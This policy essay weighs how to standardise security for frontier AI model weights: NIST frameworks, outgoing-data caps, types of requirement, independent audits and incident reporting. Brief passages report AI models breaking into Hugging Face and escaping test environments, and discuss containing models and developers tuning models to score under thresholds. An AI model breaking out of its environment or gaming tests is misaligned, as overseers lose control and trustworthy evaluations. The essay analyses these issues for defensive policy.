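The experience of two agencies with more power than NIST is good evidence that software practice is hard to standardise. In 1987 the Defense Department ordered its programmers to use Ada, a language it had developed to improve the quality of code. Many projects ignored the order. About fifteen years after Ada appeared, it had only 2 per cent of the software market, and the department dropped the requirement in 1997. The Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medical devices before sale, drafted a software policy in 1987, never finished it and withdrew it in 2005. It has since proposed letting makers of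 some devices follow their own plans for later software changes.

These cases mostly concern how people write software and whether the result is good, and protecting a file from theft is a narrower problem. Choi also concedes that AI may be easier to standardise than other software, because a handful of companies lead the field and the core methods are mathematical. The small number of companies is a good reason for optimism, but the mathematics is a weaker one, since a precise description of how a model learns does not show how much harm its users will do with it.

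NIST largely avoids fixed requirements. For example, an item on newly discovered vulnerabilities in an earlier version of its Cybersecurity Framework refers to SP 800-53 controls that let each organisation choose how often to look for flaws and how quickly to repair them. A company that repairs serious flaws within a day and one that allows itself a year could both claim to follow that item.

It is less certain that NIST's software standards are loose because software is so varied. Choi considers other causes, including a 1995 law that told agencies to prefer standards from private bodies, but replies that NIST's standards were already loose before the law. However, NIST can be much firmer when a contract depends on the result. For example, an assessor can score a defence supplier against SP 800-171. NIST's frameworks are probably loose partly because nobody asked for standards that a company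 could fail.

The legal conclusion holds for the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI RMF as a whole. If a company may choose its own repair times, a court still has to decide whether those times were reasonable, which the framework was supposed to settle. This is a serious weakness in laws like Ohio's.

The conclusion does not extend to every individual control, however. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky, whose work Choi cites, propose an "inverse safe harbor" that would make developers automatically liable for certain very bad practices. Lawmakers would only have to agree that some ways of protecting weights are indefensible, such as letting someone download them with a single stolen password, and not on which way is best. Choi doubts even this approach, because there is no clear evidence that companies outside NIST's frameworks have worse results. That objection is stronger against a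 rule about whole frameworks than against a rule about a missing password check.

### Controls that a standard can fix

The strongest reply to Choi is that officials can standardise a few narrow, measurable controls even if they cannot standardise a whole process. The history he recounts supports this, since NIST successfully certified COBOL compilers and encryption products.

Limits on outgoing data could work in the same way. A standard could require that moving a full copy of a model's weights out of the company's network take at least 30 days. For a one-terabyte model, the company would have to cap outgoing traffic at about 3 megabits per second. An assessor could test the cap by trying to exceed it. The rule would not need revising for larger models, because a bigger file takes longer to copy.

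Thieves who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only seven and a half days to steal them. The standard would therefore have to define a full copy as the smallest version that still works well. Servers that answer customers may need to send far more than 3 megabits per second, so they would need a different safeguard, such as software that blocks everything except ordinary answers. Mitch and colleagues found no consensus on best practice for these limits and recommend pilot programmes, so any figure adopted now should be provisional.

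A short list of fixed controls would not stop a state that bribes two approvers or tampers with hardware before delivery. Ee and colleagues illustrate the need for several layers of defence with an accident in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and the accident defeated three of its four safety mechanisms. Because one event can disable several layers at once, a standard for weights would have to do more than count layers. It would have to test whether a single stolen administrator account could switch off more than one safeguard.

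### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-based requirements

Besides prescriptive and outcome-based rules, a standard can use risk-based requirements, which match the safeguards to the danger.

| Requirement | Can an outsider check it? | Does it survive rapid change? | Can a small firm meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: two people must approve each export of weights | Yes, often with a direct test | Poorly, unless somebody keeps revising it | It is easy to understand but may be expensive |
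| Outcome-based: state attackers must not be able to copy the weights | Only with expert judgement and simulated attacks | Well, because the firm can change its methods | With difficulty, because the firm must design its defences and justify them |
| Risk-based: protection must match the harm that theft could cause | Partly, but the outsider must also check the estimate of risk | Only while the measure of risk stays valid | More easily if a regulator sets the level than if the firm must assess itself |

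Mitch and colleagues illustrate the appeal of outcome-based rules with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule that requires a fence makes little sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on the building would protect the chemicals better. An outcome-based rule would allow these measures without being rewritten.

Even so, outcome-based rules can go stale if officials neglect the guidance that explains them, as they did for chemical plants.

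Risk-based rules depend on good categories. Schoemaker criticises federal guidance that had only two categories of risky AI, one for safety and one for rights. The guidance set the same minimum practices for an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line as for an AI system that guides a missile. RAND's tiers avoid that problem, but they rely on training compute, which is only a rough measure of danger. If developers learn to get the same hacking ability with less compute, a dangerous model could fall into a lower tier.

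Standards for small firms are harder to set in AI than in health care. A clinic with ten patients a day holds fewer records than a hospital, so lighter rules make sense. But a 50-person company's highly capable model is as valuable to a thief as a large company's model. Requirements should therefore depend on what the model can do. Small developers of ordinary models would face few requirements, while a small developer of a dangerous model might need public help or a shared secure data centre.

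No single type of standard passes all three tests, so a mixture makes sense. Every developer of a dangerous model should have to meet a short list of fixed controls. Developers of the most dangerous models should also have to meet an outcome-based requirement, which government testers would check by attacking their defences. The regulator should set each model's risk level, because developers have a reason to rate their own models' risk low.

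### Proposals and their costs

AI risk standards should contain more precise commitments than the White House's 2023 commitments, which were vague. For example, the 2026 Accord's "robust internal controls" could be replaced with a promise that, from a set date, software will review every action that AI agents take on research clusters. Each company would publish the scope of the review and evidence that it works. However, companies will promise less once outsiders can tell when they break a promise. Publishing the exceptions to the review would also help attackers, so companies should show those only to an assessor.

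AI risk standards should use independent assessors because self-assessment has a poor record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. When an assessor sees private information, the developer can heavily influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes. The paper proposes audits with secure access to private information and several levels of assurance.

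Such audits cost more as the level of assurance rises, and the assessor's notes on a developer's weaknesses would be worth stealing. Schoemaker recommends saving full audits for the riskiest systems. Before CMMC, the Defense Department used a similar tiered approach: self-assessment for low confidence, a document review and an interview for medium, and a site visit for high. Schoemaker would also leave final approval to government officials, as FedRAMP does. A company could still choose a lenient assessor, so the regulator should pick the assessor too, even if the company pays.

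Publishing the criteria addresses the concern, raised by the Federation of American Scientists and others, that the rules for the government's tests of frontier models are secret. However, a developer that knows the threshold can train a model to score just below it. Officials can reduce this risk by keeping the test questions secret and changing them often.

Scheduled revision would prevent a repeat of what happened with the Orange Book, whose drafters knew about its faults but could not get the text reopened. A standard for frontier AI probably needs a yearly review and a quicker procedure for urgent gaps, such as the automated account in the earlier example. NIST's "Zero Drafts" pilot project produces early versions of AI standards quickly. Mitch and colleagues warn that speed can leave people out and fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it is the best one. Frequent changes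 also cost companies money because they have to check their systems against each new version. A one-year grace period, like the one in Ohio's law, would help with ordinary changes but would be far too long for a gap that attackers are already using.

Protected reporting would address the slow, piecemeal disclosures of 2026. The regulator RAND proposes would receive reports of significant incidents within 72 hours, publish yearly findings without naming companies, and protect employees who report violations. But it could also fine the company that sent the report, which would discourage companies from being candid about near misses.

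Aviation avoids this by sending pilots' reports to NASA. An equivalent for AI would need a separate office with its own budget and staff. It would also let some careless companies escape punishment, so the protection for companies that report should have exclusions like aviation's.

### Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to AI

Adapting an existing security framework would supply the detailed catalogue of AI controls that is now missing. Ee and colleagues describe three ways to organise such a catalogue and find a weakness in each.

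A functional framework groups activities under headings such as Govern and Measure, as the AI RMF does. It covers company-wide issues such as insider threats, but it makes it hard to tell which activities matter most. A lifecycle framework assigns checks to each stage of development, which encourages developers to deal with problems early, but it can miss safeguards that do not belong to any one stage. A threat-based framework lists attackers' methods. It helps defenders prepare for known attacks but does not cover accidents.

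Irregular's 2026 tests show why one approach is not enough. A list of attackers' methods would not have helped much, because no outsider was attacking. A lifecycle framework could have required someone to confirm, before each test, that the environment had no route to the internet. A functional framework could have made one person responsible for outside testers. Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach and then adding the other two, because the functional approach had the most existing material.

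NIST has made some progress since then. Its *SP 800-218A* extends its secure software framework to companies that produce AI models, and its planned overlays will build on that document and SP 800-53. The resulting standard depends heavily on its starting point. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that a breach would do moderate harm and that the organisation already has the matching controls. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, another adaptation of SP 800-53, starts from the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that handle secret information. A moderate starting point is reasonable for a bank's fraud detector but too low for the weights of a frontier model.

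The main drawback of adapting security frameworks is that they mostly treat the system as the thing to protect and people as the source of danger. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the danger came from the system itself. SP 800-53 can help contain a model, because limits on access apply to software accounts as well as to staff. It is much less useful for judging whether a model is likely to misbehave, which will need new standards based on testing.

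### The case against binding standards now

Opponents of binding rules have a strong argument that it is too early for them. Nobody yet knows the best way to protect a frontier model from a state, and researchers know even less about how to measure a model's intentions. A law passed now could force companies to spend money on the wrong safeguards, as the Orange Book did with features that few customers wanted. Strict rules could also favour rich companies over small ones and slow American developers while Chinese competitors continue. And companies already have a commercial reason to guard their weights, which are very expensive to produce.

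The current administration broadly agrees. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the administration has not ruled out going further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

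Government helped zero trust spread, but there is little sign that it caused the invention. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025) use zero trust to support the common reply that rules encourage innovation. They think it emerged because of policy pressure and technical constraints. The dates do not fit the policy part very well, since Google began its version about a decade before the federal guidance and deadlines.

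Stewart Gloster and Bruce also credit the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which governs security at federal agencies, with making security a priority. Choi collects evidence against the earlier version of that law. Critics called that version a paperwork exercise, and reported incidents rose by more than 1,120 per cent between 2006 and 2014. More attacks and better detection could explain much of that rise, so the figure does not prove that the law failed, but the law's record does not make a good case for binding rules either.

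A developer's commercial interest in security is not enough, because much of the harm from a theft of model weights would fall on the public, as it would after a security failure at a hospital or chemical plant. Competition from China is also a weak reason to leave weights unprotected, since a competitor that stole a model would gain the lead for almost nothing.

The argument about timing is strong against a detailed law on how models should behave, because the tests are immature and developers change their methods every few months. But it gives little reason to delay requiring two approvals for exports, strong login checks and prompt reports of serious incidents, since other industries have used such measures for years. Only a few companies would have to comply, and most of them say they already do much of this.

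Waiting also causes problems for the parts of security that take longest to build. The SL5 Task Force included facilities, hardware and staffing in the first version of its standard because developers have to plan them years ahead. A company designing a data centre today can put model weights in an isolated section at modest extra cost. If the requirement arrives after the building opens, the company may have to shut down part of it to comply, and will have a much stronger case for an exemption.
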